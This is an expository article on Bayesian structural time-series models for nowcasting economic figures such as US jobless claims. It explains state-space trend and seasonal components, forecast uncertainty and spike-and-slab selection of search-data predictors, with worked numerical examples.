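# Bayesian Structural Time-Series Models for Economic Nowcasting and Their Use as Benchmarks

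## What is nowcasting, and where does this model come from?

A Bayesian structural time-series model, or BSTS, is a model for data recorded at regular intervals, such as weekly or monthly economic figures. It splits a series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a regression on outside predictors (a weighted sum of other series that tend to move with the first), and estimates them together. The statistician Steven Scott and the economist Hal Varian built it at Google in the early 2010s, chiefly to estimate economic figures in the days or weeks before a statistical agency publishes them. Economists call such an estimate a nowcast.

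### Initial claims

Scott and Varian's motivating example was US initial claims, the weekly number of new applications for unemployment insurance. Economists use the series as a proxy for layoffs and an early indicator of recession. Each week ends on a Saturday, and the Labor Department usually publishes the count the following Thursday. The week ending November 28, 2026 had no official figure until December 3, when the department reported 181,000 claims, the lowest since May 1969 according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026).

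By that Saturday night the layoffs and the applications had already happened. Some of the people who lost their jobs had presumably searched for "unemployment office" or "file for unemployment", and Google can count searches as they come in. A nowcast uses evidence like this to estimate a figure for the current period, or for one that has just ended, before the official figure is out, whereas an ordinary forecast concerns a future period.

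In *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package*, Scott distinguishes two sources of information about the current value of a series, $y_t$. One is the series' own past, $y_{t-1}, y_{t-2}, \ldots$, which shows its trend and yearly pattern. The other is a set of predictors, $x_t$, that move with $y_t$ but are available without its delay. On the evening of November 28, for example, published claims data ran only to the week ending November 21, but a forecaster could have had search counts up to that evening.

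Past values alone usually predict claims well. When Varian and Hyunyoung Choi, a Google colleague, regressed the logarithm of claims on its value a week earlier, they got a coefficient of 0.98. That is very nearly a random walk, a series whose next value is the current one plus an unpredictable step, so the best guess from the past is the last number. For the November week, that guess would have been 189,000, which is off by 8,000, or about 4 percent. But the rule lags by a week whenever layoffs surge, which is when people most want an early figure. In the slides for a talk, *Predicting the Present with Bayesian Structural Time Series*, Scott and Varian (2013) wrote, "Prediction is easy when nothing is changing." They wanted to use search data to capture the sudden changes.

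The series' own past values can also become outdated. During the US government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, the Labor Department skipped all seven weekly jobless claims releases due from October 2 through November 13, according to a department note in tedmag's *weekly jobless claims fall*. For anyone who relied on these releases, the latest available value grew older each week, while searches remained as easy to count as before.

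### Lags, vintages and mixed frequencies

The publication lag is the time between the end of a period and the first official figure for it. The lag is five days for unemployment claims and about two weeks for the Census Bureau's monthly index of sales by car dealers, one of the series that Choi and Varian studied. A longer lag makes a nowcast more useful and gives the forecaster more time to gather other evidence.

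Economic statistics are usually revised after they are first published, and each version, as it stood on a given date, is called a vintage. The US Department of Labor first put jobless claims for the week ending November 21, 2026 at 189,000, as reported in webindia123's *US weekly jobless claims hit four-month low of 189,000* (2026). Eight days later it raised the figure to 191,000, according to a statement quoted in webindia123's *US initial jobless claims decline by 10,000 to 181,000; continuing claims rise* (2026). Revisions can also lower a figure. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026), released on June 4, cut the preceding week's claims from 215,000 to 212,000.

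These changes are small, but they matter when the errors being compared are also small. A nowcast of 190,000 for the week ending November 21 would have been 1,000 too high against the first vintage and 1,000 too low against the second. A researcher who tests a method on data downloaded years later usually has the final vintage of every series, including past values that no forecaster had at the time. Readers can mix up vintages even on the day of a release. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried on December 3 gave 189,000 as the revised figure, though it was the original one.

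The forecaster must also decide which series to nowcast, because the department publishes claims with and without seasonal adjustment (a correction for patterns that recur each year). The adjusted count fell by 10,000 between the last two weeks of November, while the raw count fell by 31,972. Thomas Simons, an economist at the financial firm Jefferies, called the adjusted number "good, but difficult to trust", since the adjustment is always noisy around Thanksgiving. Choi and Varian used the adjusted series, but Scott fits BSTS to the raw one because the model has its own seasonal component.

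Gross domestic product (GDP) is harder to nowcast because it is quarterly while most of the evidence about it is monthly, a mismatch forecasters call mixed frequencies. A simple remedy is to add up or average the faster series to match the frequency of the slower one. For example, to estimate monthly visitor numbers to Hong Kong, Choi and Varian averaged a search index over the first two weeks of each month. The tourist board published its count a month late, so their estimate was available about six weeks earlier.

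The monthly series also have different publication lags, which averaging does not fix. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, used about 200 monthly US series that came out in 35 releases a month. Industrial production releases cover the previous month, while surveys cover the month in which they appear. When the series are lined up by date, the most recent months therefore have values for some variables and blanks for others. Giannone, Reichlin and Small called this a "jagged edge". Cutting every series back to the last complete month would remove the blanks but also discard the newest data.

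Central banks had long dealt with GDP through bridge equations, small regressions that link quarterly growth to one or a few monthly indicators. A dynamic factor model takes in far more data, on the assumption that a few unobserved common factors drive many economic indicators at once. Giannone and colleagues joined the two ideas. They extracted the factors from all 200 series, jagged edge included, and regressed GDP growth on the factors. In their notation the nowcast is

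$$\hat{y}_{q} = E[\,y_{q} \mid \Omega_{v}\,],$$

the expected growth rate in quarter $q$ given $\Omega_v$, everything published up to release $v$. Each release enlarges $\Omega$ and produces a new nowcast. If nobody revised old data, the expected squared error could only shrink or stay put as the quarter went on, and the size of each drop would measure how much that release was worth.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

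The word "Bayesian" in the model's name refers to a way of learning from data that starts with an explicit statement of belief. The prior is a probability distribution over the unknown quantities before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the data that did come in, worked out for each possible value of the unknowns. Multiply the two, rescale so that the probabilities add up to one, and the result is the posterior, the belief after seeing the data. With $\theta$ for the unknowns and $y$ for the data,

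$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that searches for some phrase track claims, and an 80 percent chance that they are unrelated to claims. Searches and claims then jump together, which has a probability of 0.4 if the searches track claims and 0.05 if they don't. Multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the probability that the phrase is useful rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04), or two thirds. BSTS does something similar for every candidate predictor, using a "spike-and-slab" prior that lets a predictor's weight be exactly zero.

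A posterior from one set of data can serve as the prior for the next. Google's search data begin only in January 2004, but many economic series go back much further. Scott and Varian (2015), in *Bayesian Variable Selection for Nowcasting Economic Time Series*, suggest using a series' long history to estimate how much its trend tends to change over time, then using that estimate as a prior when modeling the shorter period that the search data cover. The prior matters most when data are scarce, as they are with only a hundred or so monthly observations.

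### Measuring the error

To judge a nowcast one waits for the official figure and takes the difference, the error $e_t$. Two summaries of a run of errors are common:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2}.$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the forecast errors. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight than the MAE does.

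A method whose errors over three weeks are 1, −2 and 7 thousand claims has an MAE of (1 + 2 + 7)/3 = 3.33 and an RMSE of √((1 + 4 + 49)/3) = 4.24. A reference method that misses by exactly 4 thousand every week has an MAE and an RMSE of 4. Relative RMSE is the method's RMSE divided by the reference's, here 4.24/4 = 1.06, and a value above 1 means that the method did worse. But the ratio of the two MAEs is 3.33/4 = 0.83, which makes the same method look clearly better.

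Both verdicts are valid, since RMSE gives more weight than MAE to the week with the error of 7. In claims data the largest errors cluster around the start of recessions, so there is a fair case for using RMSE. Because the measures weight errors differently, one study's gain in MAE can't be compared directly with another's gain in RMSE.

### Where the model comes from

The oldest part of BSTS is the structural time-series model, which the econometrician Andrew Harvey set out in a 1989 book. The model treats a series as a sum of interpretable parts, such as a level, a slope and a seasonal effect, and lets each drift over time. The Kalman filter recursively updates the estimates of these parts, and their uncertainty, each time an observation arrives. Scott and Varian credit Harvey, among others, with promoting the filter for forecasting.

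Giannone and colleagues gave nowcasting its standard formal treatment in a 2008 article in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, using official and financial series that Federal Reserve staff already followed. Varian and Choi (2009) instead used search data. Their April 2009 post for Google, *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, argued that searches for cars in the first weeks of March might help estimate March car sales, which would not be published until mid-April. Varian's 2011 keynote to Australian economists became an article with the same title (Choi and Varian, 2012).

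Google Trends is a public index of search activity. Google divides the number of searches for a term in a region by all searches in that region, then scales the result so that the highest value in the period is 100. A rising line therefore means that the term's share of searches is growing, even if the number of searches for it is falling. Google computes the index from a sample, and Choi and Varian warned that the values shift by a few percent from one day to the next, so a predictor, like an official statistic, can have different vintages depending on when it was downloaded.

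Their models were deliberately simple. They regressed a series on its own past values, added one or two search categories that seemed relevant, and compared the errors. They claimed no advance in method and offered the models as baselines for others to improve. For initial claims, adding search data raised the mean absolute error from 3.37 to 3.68 percent in one-step-ahead tests on weeks not yet used to fit the regression. Within the recession of December 2007 to June 2009, however, it lowered the error from 3.98 to 3.44 percent.

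That second result is encouraging, but it rests on a single recession, and a forecaster in the autumn of 2007 could not have known that the favorable period was about to begin. Choi and Varian also examined four turning points in the series. Adding search data reduced the error by 22 and 12 percent at two of them and by about 3 percent or less at the others.

The approach was also limited because someone had to choose the search categories by hand. The choice is easy for unemployment claims, but it was far from obvious for consumer confidence in Australia, another of Choi and Varian's examples. Google offered several hundred categories, too many for an ordinary regression on about a hundred months of data, and Choi and Varian let a spike-and-slab regression choose among them. It picked two vehicle categories, plausibly because of the price of gasoline, and "Crime & Justice", which they could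 not explain.

Scott and Varian (2014), in *Predicting the Present with Bayesian Structural Time Series*, combined Harvey's kind of trend and seasonal model with spike-and-slab selection among the predictors. The system draws many versions of the model from the posterior and averages their nowcasts, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of predictors. Their 2015 chapter applied the same combination to consumer sentiment and gun sales. In the claims example, too, the search data helped mostly during the recession. Scott released the method as bsts, a free R package, and researchers usually compare newer nowcasting methods with this version, the original BSTS. Analysts also use BSTS to estimate the effect of an intervention such as an advertising campaign, by subtracting the predicted outcome without it from the actual outcome.

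## How do the trend and seasonal parts describe a series?

A structural time-series model tracks unobserved quantities, such as the level, slope and seasonal effects of a series, which together make up the model's state.

Two equations define the model, and statisticians call the pair its state-space form. Scott writes them as

$$y_t = Z_t^{\top}\alpha_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

$$\alpha_{t+1} = T_t\,\alpha_t + R_t\,\eta_t.$$

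The observation equation, on the first line, links the published figure $y_t$ to the state $\alpha_t$, a list of $d$ numbers. $Z_t$ is a list of $d$ weights that determine which parts of the state enter the figure. The noise $\varepsilon_t$ is normally distributed around zero and affects only this week's figure.

The transition equation carries the state forward one period. Multiplying the current state by the $d \times d$ matrix $T_t$ gives the expected next state. The vector $\eta_t$ contains $q$ random shocks, and the $d \times q$ matrix $R_t$ determines which parts of the state each shock changes. A shock in $\eta_t$ stays in the state and affects later figures too. Most entries in $Z_t$, $T_t$ and $R_t$ are zeros and ones.

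What Scott and Varian call "a good default model" fills in this frame with a trend, a seasonal pattern and a regression:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \tau_t + \beta^{\top}x_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \delta_t + u_t,$$

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + v_t,$$

$$\tau_{t+1} = -(\tau_t + \tau_{t-1} + \dots + \tau_{t-S+2}) + w_t.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the level of the series and $\delta_t$ is its slope, the expected change in the level from one period to the next. The seasonal effect is $\tau_t$, and $S$ is the number of seasons in a year, 52 for weekly data. The predictors are $x_t$, as before, and $\beta$ contains their weights. The shocks $u_t$, $v_t$ and $w_t$ are independent and normal with mean zero. Their variances $\sigma_u^2$, $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$, along with the noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, determine how quickly each part of the model can change.

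### The level

Take away the slope, the seasonal pattern and the predictors, and the local level model remains:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + u_t.$$

The level is a random walk, and each observation is the level plus noise. If jobless claims over four weeks are 200, 204, 196 and 212 thousand, the rise of 16 thousand in the last week could be a real increase in layoffs, which would persist, or noise, which would not. The share of the rise that the model attributes to the level depends on the variance of the level's weekly changes relative to the variance of the noise.

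If $\sigma_u^2 = 0$, the level never changes. Every figure is the same constant plus noise, so the best forecast is the mean of the past values, 203 thousand, which weights all weeks equally. If $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 = 0$, there is no noise and every change is a change in the level, so the best forecast is the last value, 212 thousand. This last-value rule already does well for claims in ordinary weeks.

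When both variances are positive, the best forecast is a weighted average of past observations, with weights that shrink exponentially with age. This method is called exponential smoothing. Scott points out that the next level depends only on the current one, but the forecast depends on every past observation because the current level is not observed directly.

### The slope

A local level model forecasts the same number for next week and next year, so its forecasts tend to be too low when a series climbs for months. If claims are 300, 320 and 340 thousand in successive weeks, the forecast is an average of past values and can't exceed 340 thousand. It will probably be too low again the week after. Adding a slope of about 20 thousand per week would put the forecast near 360 thousand.

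The local linear trend adds a slope that follows its own random walk. In their 2015 chapter, Scott and Varian present it as a more flexible version of a regression on time, $y_t = \mu + bt + \beta x_t + e_t$, in which the level $\mu$ and slope $b$ are constant. Setting $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ to zero makes the trend a straight line.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Table D1 Some of the Principal Models in the Structural Framework* (2011) sorts the useful cases between a straight line and the full local linear trend by which variances are zero. If only $\sigma_v^2$ is zero, the level grows at a constant rate plus random shocks. If only $\sigma_u^2$ is zero, the level changes only through its slope, so the trend is a smooth curve.

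### The seasonal pattern

Seasonal effects are departures from the level, so they should sum to about zero over a year. Otherwise one could add 10 to every seasonal effect, subtract 10 from the level and get the same series, and no amount of data could distinguish the two versions. The default model prevents this by making each new effect equal, on average, to minus the sum of the previous $S-1$ effects.

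With quarterly data, $S = 4$. Suppose the average weekly claims figure runs 15 thousand below the level in spring, 10 thousand below it in summer and 5 thousand above it in autumn. The expected winter effect is then

$$-(-15 - 10 + 5) = 20.$$

If the level in autumn is 210 and the slope is 2, the expected winter figure is 210 + 2 + 20 = 232 thousand. The whole calculation fits the state-space form with a state of five numbers, $\alpha_t = (\mu_t, \delta_t, \tau_t, \tau_{t-1}, \tau_{t-2})$, and

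$$Z = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad
T = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0&0\\0&0&-1&-1&-1\\0&0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
R = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $T$ by the autumn state (210, 2, 5, −10, −15) gives (212, 2, 20, 5, −10), and $Z$ adds the first and third entries to get 232. The last two rows of $T$ move the seasonal effects 5 and −10 one place back. The trend occupies the top left block of $T$ and the seasonal pattern the bottom right, and all entries outside these blocks are zero, so an analyst can replace one block without rewriting the other.

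Predictors with constant coefficients add only one entry to the state. That entry is fixed at 1, and its weight in $Z_t$ is $\beta^{\top}x_t$. For weekly claims, the state therefore has 54 entries (a level, a slope, 51 seasonal effects and the regression), however many search terms the forecaster tries.

The shock $w_t$ lets the pattern change. If the winter effect is 23 instead of 20, the expected effect for the following spring becomes −(23 + 5 − 10) = −18 instead of −15. Summer and autumn stay at −10 and 5, and the next winter is expected at 23 again. A single shock therefore changes winter permanently, and spring alone absorbs the offset, which is a little odd as a description of an economy. Harvey (2006), in *Seasonality and unobserved components models*, usually prefers a version in which all the effects drift at every step, with shocks constrained to cancel. In both versions, the forecast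 repeats the latest pattern every year.

A drifting seasonal pattern fits a sudden change poorly. Harvey's example is the number of marriages in the UK. Until the end of 1968, a couple could claim the married person's tax allowance for the entire tax year in which they married. The tax year begins in April, so couples had a reason to marry by March. When the rule ended, weddings moved from the first quarter to the second almost immediately. Harvey's drifting seasonal model could fit the switch only if the pattern changed quickly throughout the series. Adding three variables for a one-time break in 1969 cut the estimated standard deviation of the seasonal shocks from 2.69 to 1.36 and the typical one-step-ahead error from 7.91 to 5.66.

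In weekly data, a 52-season pattern covers only 364 days, so it slips against the calendar by about a week every five or six years. Scott and Varian judged this unimportant for the short span of search data they had. For a model fitted today to data starting in 2004, the slippage is about four weeks, which is harder to ignore, although drift in the seasonal effects can absorb some of it.

Estimating 51 seasonal effects also takes a lot of data. *Bayesian Structural Time Series* (Scott, 2025), the manual for the bsts package, describes a seasonal component built from a sine and a cosine wave for each frequency. Five frequencies would need 10 state entries instead of 51. Harvey thinks that dropping the high frequencies suits something that changes slowly, like temperature, but may not suit economic series with sharp peaks at certain times of the year. Raw jobless claims, which swing around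 holidays, seem to have such peaks.

### How uncertainty grows with the horizon

The default trend is good at short distances and poor at long ones, and the reason is a matter of counting shocks. Suppose a forecaster knows today's level and slope exactly. After $h$ periods the level will be

$$\mu_{t+h} = \mu_t + h\,\delta_t + \sum_{j=0}^{h-1}u_{t+j} + \sum_{j=0}^{h-2}(h-1-j)\,v_{t+j}.$$

Each level shock $u$ enters once and stays. A slope shock $v$ does more, because it changes the amount added to the level in every later period. The earliest slope shock has acted $h-1$ times by the end, the next one $h-2$ times, and so on down to 1. Variances add, and multiplying a shock by $k$ multiplies its variance by $k^2$, so

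$$\operatorname{Var}(\mu_{t+h}) = h\,\sigma_u^2 + \frac{(h-1)\,h\,(2h-1)}{6}\,\sigma_v^2.$$

The level's part of the forecast variance grows in proportion to the horizon, and the slope's part grows roughly with the cube of the horizon. The noise in the published figure adds the same $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ at any horizon. The seasonal shocks add little, at most $2\sigma_w^2$ within the first year and $2\sigma_w^2$ more for each further year.

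Suppose the level shocks have a standard deviation of 1 and the slope shocks 0.1. Four weeks ahead, the level shocks add 4 to the forecast variance and the slope shocks add only 14 × 0.01 = 0.14. From week 19 onward, the slope shocks add more than the level shocks. Fifty-two weeks ahead, the level shocks add 52 and the slope shocks about 455, so the standard deviation of the forecast is 22.5, compared with 7.2 without the slope shocks.

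A weekly claims nowcast usually looks one step past the last published figure, so $h = 1$ and the slope shocks add nothing to the forecast variance. Even after seven weeks without data, as in the 2025 shutdown, they would contribute only 0.91, against 7 from the level shocks. The trend can therefore react quickly to a change of direction with little added forecast variance.

Today's slope has to be estimated, and errors in the estimate make long-range forecasts even less reliable. An error of 0.5 in the weekly slope shifts next week's forecast by 0.5 and the forecast for a year ahead by 26. The documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, also warns that uncertainty about the slope in its local linear trend compounds quickly.

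### Trends for longer horizons

Long horizons matter when analysts use the model to estimate the effect of an advertising campaign, because the predictions may have to run for months. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Causal Impact Using Bayesian Structural Time-Series Models*, describe the long-range intervals from a local linear trend as "implausibly wide" and offer a trend whose slope returns to a long-run value:

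$$\delta_{t+1} = D + \rho(\delta_t - D) + v_t, \qquad |\rho| < 1.$$

This is the semilocal linear trend in Scott's package. $D$ is the long-run slope, and $\rho$ is the share of any departure from $D$ that carries over into the next period. With $\rho = 0.9$, a slope shock of 0.1 moves the level by at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 in total. Under the random-walk slope, the same shock has moved the level by 5.1 after 52 weeks, and the effect keeps growing.

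A more drastic remedy is to make the level itself autoregressive, so each value is a fraction of the previous one plus a shock: $\mu_{t+1} = \rho\mu_t + u_t$. The level's variance then rises toward a limit of $\sigma_u^2/(1-\rho^2)$. The table gives the variance of the trend at several horizons for $\sigma_u = 1$, $\sigma_v = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, assuming the current state, $\rho$ and $D$ are known exactly.

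| Weeks ahead | Local level | Local linear trend | Semilocal trend | Autoregressive level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.14 | 4.12 | 3.00 |
| 13 | 13 | 19.5 | 16.0 | 4.92 |
| 52 | 52 | 507 | 89 | 5.26 |

Four weeks ahead, the semilocal trend is almost indistinguishable from the local linear trend, but a year ahead its variance is less than a fifth as large. That variance still grows without limit because the level remains a random walk. The autoregressive level gives tight intervals because it makes the strong assumption that the series always returns to the same value, which would describe a stock index or GDP poorly.

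Scott uses five years of daily closing values of the S&P 500, the US stock index, to forecast the next 360 days with a local linear trend and with a semilocal trend. The central forecasts are quite similar, but the local linear trend gives much wider intervals, which leave a small probability that the index ends up near zero within the year. At 360 steps, slope shocks add more to the forecast variance than level shocks unless their standard deviation is less than about 1/207 of that of the level shocks, so even a tiny estimated slope variance is enough to produce such wide intervals. Scott finds the semilocal trend's intervals more in keeping with how the index had moved before, but based this judgment of plausibility on one series and did not check either set of intervals against what the index then did.

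Brodersen and colleagues ran a check of that kind on 256 simulated series with a six-month campaign. Their model had a local level and no slope, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true effect about 95 percent of the time at all durations. But they had generated the data from a model of the same form, so the test favored it.

### Choosing the components

The choice between a random-walk slope and a semilocal slope depends first on the forecast horizon. For forecasts one or a few steps ahead, the two give intervals of nearly the same width, as the table shows, so the analyst can choose whichever follows turns in the series better. For forecasts a year ahead, the choice can matter more than anything else in the model.

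Analysts usually decide whether to include a seasonal component by looking at the data, and Brodersen and colleagues say that seasonality will usually be obvious. Scott and Varian left the component out for the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index, which is not very seasonal, and included it for the FBI's monthly count of background checks on gun buyers, which is. A series that a statistical agency has already seasonally adjusted generally doesn't need a seasonal component.

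Harvey gives an example of seasonality that is easy to miss. Spanish three-month interest rates from 1977 to 2001 show no seasonal pattern at a casual glance, and the estimated seasonal effects at the end of the period are far from significant. But the fitted seasonal component has a fairly strong pattern until the mid-1980s, and Harvey's preferred test firmly rejects the hypothesis of no seasonality.

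The slope could be dropped for the same series. Harvey estimated the slope variance as zero, and the remaining constant slope was small and statistically insignificant, so a local level would have done as well. Grassi and Proietti (2014), in *Characterising economic trends by Bayesian stochastic model specification search*, studied a larger set of US macroeconomic series and concluded that an autoregression with a constant intercept and slope describes most of them better. Their results favor fixing the slope, a milder step than removing it. The autoregressive coefficients were close to the random-walk value, so over a few periods the model would differ only slightly from a drifting level.

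The original BSTS does not choose automatically whether to include a slope. Its default priors on the variances are very weak, equivalent to about a fiftieth of one observation in the version that Brodersen and colleagues describe, but they give no probability to a variance of exactly zero. Any slope the analyst includes therefore drifts a little, which is enough to spoil a long forecast. Scott and Varian noted in their slides that the spike-and-slab method could select state components as well as predictors. Without such selection, an analyst can fit the model with and without a slope and compare the one-step-ahead errors, which the package computes during fitting. This comparison works well for nowcasting but is nearly useless for judging year-ahead intervals.

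A drifting slope is hardest to justify when the series is already a growth rate. The slope of GDP growth is the rate at which growth speeds up or slows down, and a random-walk slope lets growth do either without limit. *Nowcasting Growth using Google Trends Data* (2020) modifies the model partly to keep the trend from overfitting, which means treating noise as a lasting change.

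## How does the model choose among many outside predictors?

Search data supply far more candidate predictors for the regression term, $\beta^{\top}x_t$, than a researcher can tell apart using a short series. In their 2015 chapter, Scott and Varian nowcast consumer sentiment with 100 monthly observations and 151 candidate Google Trends categories, which they had already narrowed by judgment from about 300.

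Ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimize total squared error, does not work here. A regression on 100 predictors unrelated to the outcome can reproduce 100 observations exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model will predict next month well. Trying every subset of the 151 categories is also infeasible, because there are about $3 \times 10^{45}$ of them.

Scott and Varian start from the belief that most candidate predictors are useless, without specifying which ones. They express this belief with a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each coefficient a positive probability of being exactly zero (the spike) and spreads the rest of the probability over a wide range of values (the slab).

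### The prior and its settings

Let $\gamma_j$ be 1 if predictor $j$ has a nonzero coefficient and 0 if it doesn't. The whole string of zeros and ones, $\gamma$, identifies one subset of the predictors, and $\beta_\gamma$ contains that subset's coefficients. The prior has three factors:

$$p(\beta,\gamma,\sigma_\varepsilon^{-2}) = p(\beta_\gamma \mid \gamma,\sigma_\varepsilon^{2})\; p(\sigma_\varepsilon^{-2}\mid\gamma)\; p(\gamma).$$

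The last factor is the spike. It treats each predictor's inclusion as a separate coin toss that comes up 1 with probability $\pi_j$:

$$p(\gamma) = \prod_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j^{\gamma_j}(1-\pi_j)^{1-\gamma_j}.$$

An analyst who expects about $k$ of the $K$ candidates to matter, and has no idea which, sets every $\pi_j$ to $k/K$.

The slab is a normal distribution for the nonzero coefficients:

$$\beta_\gamma \mid \gamma,\sigma_\varepsilon^2 \sim N\!\left(b_\gamma,\; \sigma_\varepsilon^2\,(\Omega_\gamma^{-1})^{-1}\right), \qquad \Omega^{-1} = \frac{\kappa}{n}\left[(1-\lambda)X^{\top}X + \lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(X^{\top}X)\right].$$

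Here $b$ is a prior guess at the coefficients, almost always zero, and $X$ is the $n \times K$ table of predictor values. $\Omega_\gamma^{-1}$ keeps only the rows and columns for the predictors in the subset. $X^{\top}X/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ measures the information about the coefficients in all $n$ observations, so the factor $\kappa/n$ gives the prior the weight of $\kappa$ observations. With $\lambda = 0$ this is Zellner's g-prior, a standard choice. It fails when some predictors are exact linear combinations of others, which always happens in a subset with more predictors than observations. Mixing in the diagonal of $X^{\top}X$ prevents this failure.

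The remaining factor is a prior on the noise variance:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2} \sim \mathrm{Gamma}\!\left(\frac{df}{2},\frac{ss}{2}\right), \qquad ss = df\,(1-R^2)\,s_y^2.$$

The variance of the series is $s_y^2$, and $R^2$ is the share of it that the analyst expects the regression to explain. An expected $R^2$ of 0.5 is a guess that the noise variance is half the variance of the series, and $df$ is the weight given to that guess, measured in observations.

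The analyst therefore sets four numbers. The table gives their defaults from R Documentation's *Create a spike and slab prior for use with lm.spike*, which describes the function bsts calls to build the prior.

| Setting | What it determines | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Expected model size, $k$ | Each predictor's prior inclusion probability, $k/K$ | 1 |
| Expected $R^2$ | The guess at the noise variance | 0.5 |
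| Weight on the coefficient prior, $\kappa$ | The width of the slab | 0.01 |
| Weight on the variance prior, $df$ | How firmly the prior holds to the guess at the noise variance | 0.01 |

A fifth number, $\lambda$, defaults to 0.5, and analysts rarely need to change it. The guess at $R^2$ has the weight of only a hundredth of an observation, so it barely affects the results. The value of $\kappa$ is also 0.01, but it has a large effect because it makes the slab very wide. For a predictor with a standard deviation of 1, the slab's standard deviation is $\sigma_\varepsilon/\sqrt{\kappa}$, or ten times that of the noise.

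### Reading an inclusion probability

A predictor's inclusion probability is the posterior probability that its coefficient is not zero. Bayes' rule gives it most simply in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\gamma_j=1\mid y)}{P(\gamma_j=0\mid y)} = B \times \frac{\pi_j}{1-\pi_j}.$$

The Bayes factor $B$ is how many times more likely the observed data are with the predictor in the regression than without it. If one of 100 candidates has $B = 30$, that is strong evidence for that predictor by most standards.

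| Expected model size | Prior probability | Prior odds | Inclusion probability if $B=30$ | $B$ needed to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 to 99 | 0.23 | 99 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 3 to 97 | 0.48 | 32 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 5 to 95 | 0.61 | 19 |

The data are identical in all three rows, so an analyst who reads 0.23 as "probably irrelevant" and 0.61 as "probably relevant" is mostly responding to the expected model size. An inclusion probability means little without the prior probability. For example, 0.23 looks stronger once the reader knows it is 23 times the prior probability. Inclusion probabilities therefore aren't comparable between studies with different settings or different numbers of candidate predictors.

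A larger expected model size doesn't necessarily give better nowcasts. Scott raised it from 1 to 5 in his jobless claims example, which had ten search terms. This raised each term's prior probability of inclusion from about 0.1 to about 0.5. More terms entered the regression, but the one-step-ahead errors did not improve.

The Bayes factor itself depends on the slab. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner (2018), in *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection*, work it out for uncorrelated predictors and a known noise variance. Under the g-prior it is

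$$B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+g}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{t^2}{2}\cdot\frac{g}{1+g}\right), \qquad g = \frac{n}{\kappa},$$

where $t$ is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. With 100 observations and the default $\kappa$ of 0.01, $g$ is 10,000, so every predictor starts with a penalty of about 1/100. A $t$ of 4 then gives $B \approx 30$. A $t$ of 3, which most textbooks would call highly significant, gives $B \approx 0.9$, or slight evidence against the predictor.

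If the analyst sets $\kappa$ to 1 instead, the penalty eases to a factor of about 1/10. The same $t$ of 4 now gives $B \approx 274$, and with an expected model size of 1 the inclusion probability rises from 0.23 to 0.73. A larger $\kappa$ thus makes entry easier, although the word "weight" suggests the opposite. A small $\kappa$ barely pulls a coefficient toward zero once it is in the regression, but it makes entry harder because a wide slab puts most of its probability on huge coefficients that the data rule out.

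Small effects are hard to detect under any of these settings. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner simulated 100 data sets, each with 40 observations and nine predictors. Three predictors had strong effects, three had weak effects a tenth as large, and three had none. Under the g-prior, the strong predictors had inclusion probabilities above 0.5 in every data set. Each weak predictor had a probability above 0.5 in about a quarter of the data sets, and each predictor with no effect did in about a tenth. A low inclusion probability is therefore poor evidence that a predictor has no effect.

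### Why the lasso gives no exact zeros

The lasso, a popular alternative, is a regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Its estimates are the peak of the posterior under the prior $p(\beta_j) \propto \exp(-c|\beta_j|)$, where $c$ controls the strength of the penalty. The Bayesian lasso uses the same prior but draws from the whole posterior, so the drawn coefficients are not exactly zero.

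A single coefficient with a least-squares estimate of 0.5, a standard error of 1 and $c = 1$ has log posterior $-(\beta-0.5)^2/2 - |\beta|$ plus a constant. Its slope is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$ just to the right of zero and $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$ just to the left, so it peaks at exactly zero. But the posterior is continuous, so any single value has probability zero. About 63 percent of the draws will be positive, 37 percent negative and none equal to zero.

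The Bayesian lasso uses a continuous prior, so every draw would include all 151 categories and there would be no inclusion probabilities to report. The same is true of the horseshoe prior, which appears in later versions of BSTS for GDP. A spike-and-slab prior gives each coefficient a positive probability of being exactly zero, so many coefficients in a draw "are actually zeros" (Scott, 2025, *MCMC for Spike and Slab Regression*). This also saves computing time, because each draw requires matrix calculations only for the few predictors it includes.

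### Averaging over models

Each draw from the posterior contains a subset of predictors and their coefficients, and produces its own nowcast. A subset with a posterior probability of 0.3 appears in about 30 percent of the draws. A plain average of the draws' nowcasts therefore weights each subset by its posterior probability, which is called Bayesian model averaging.

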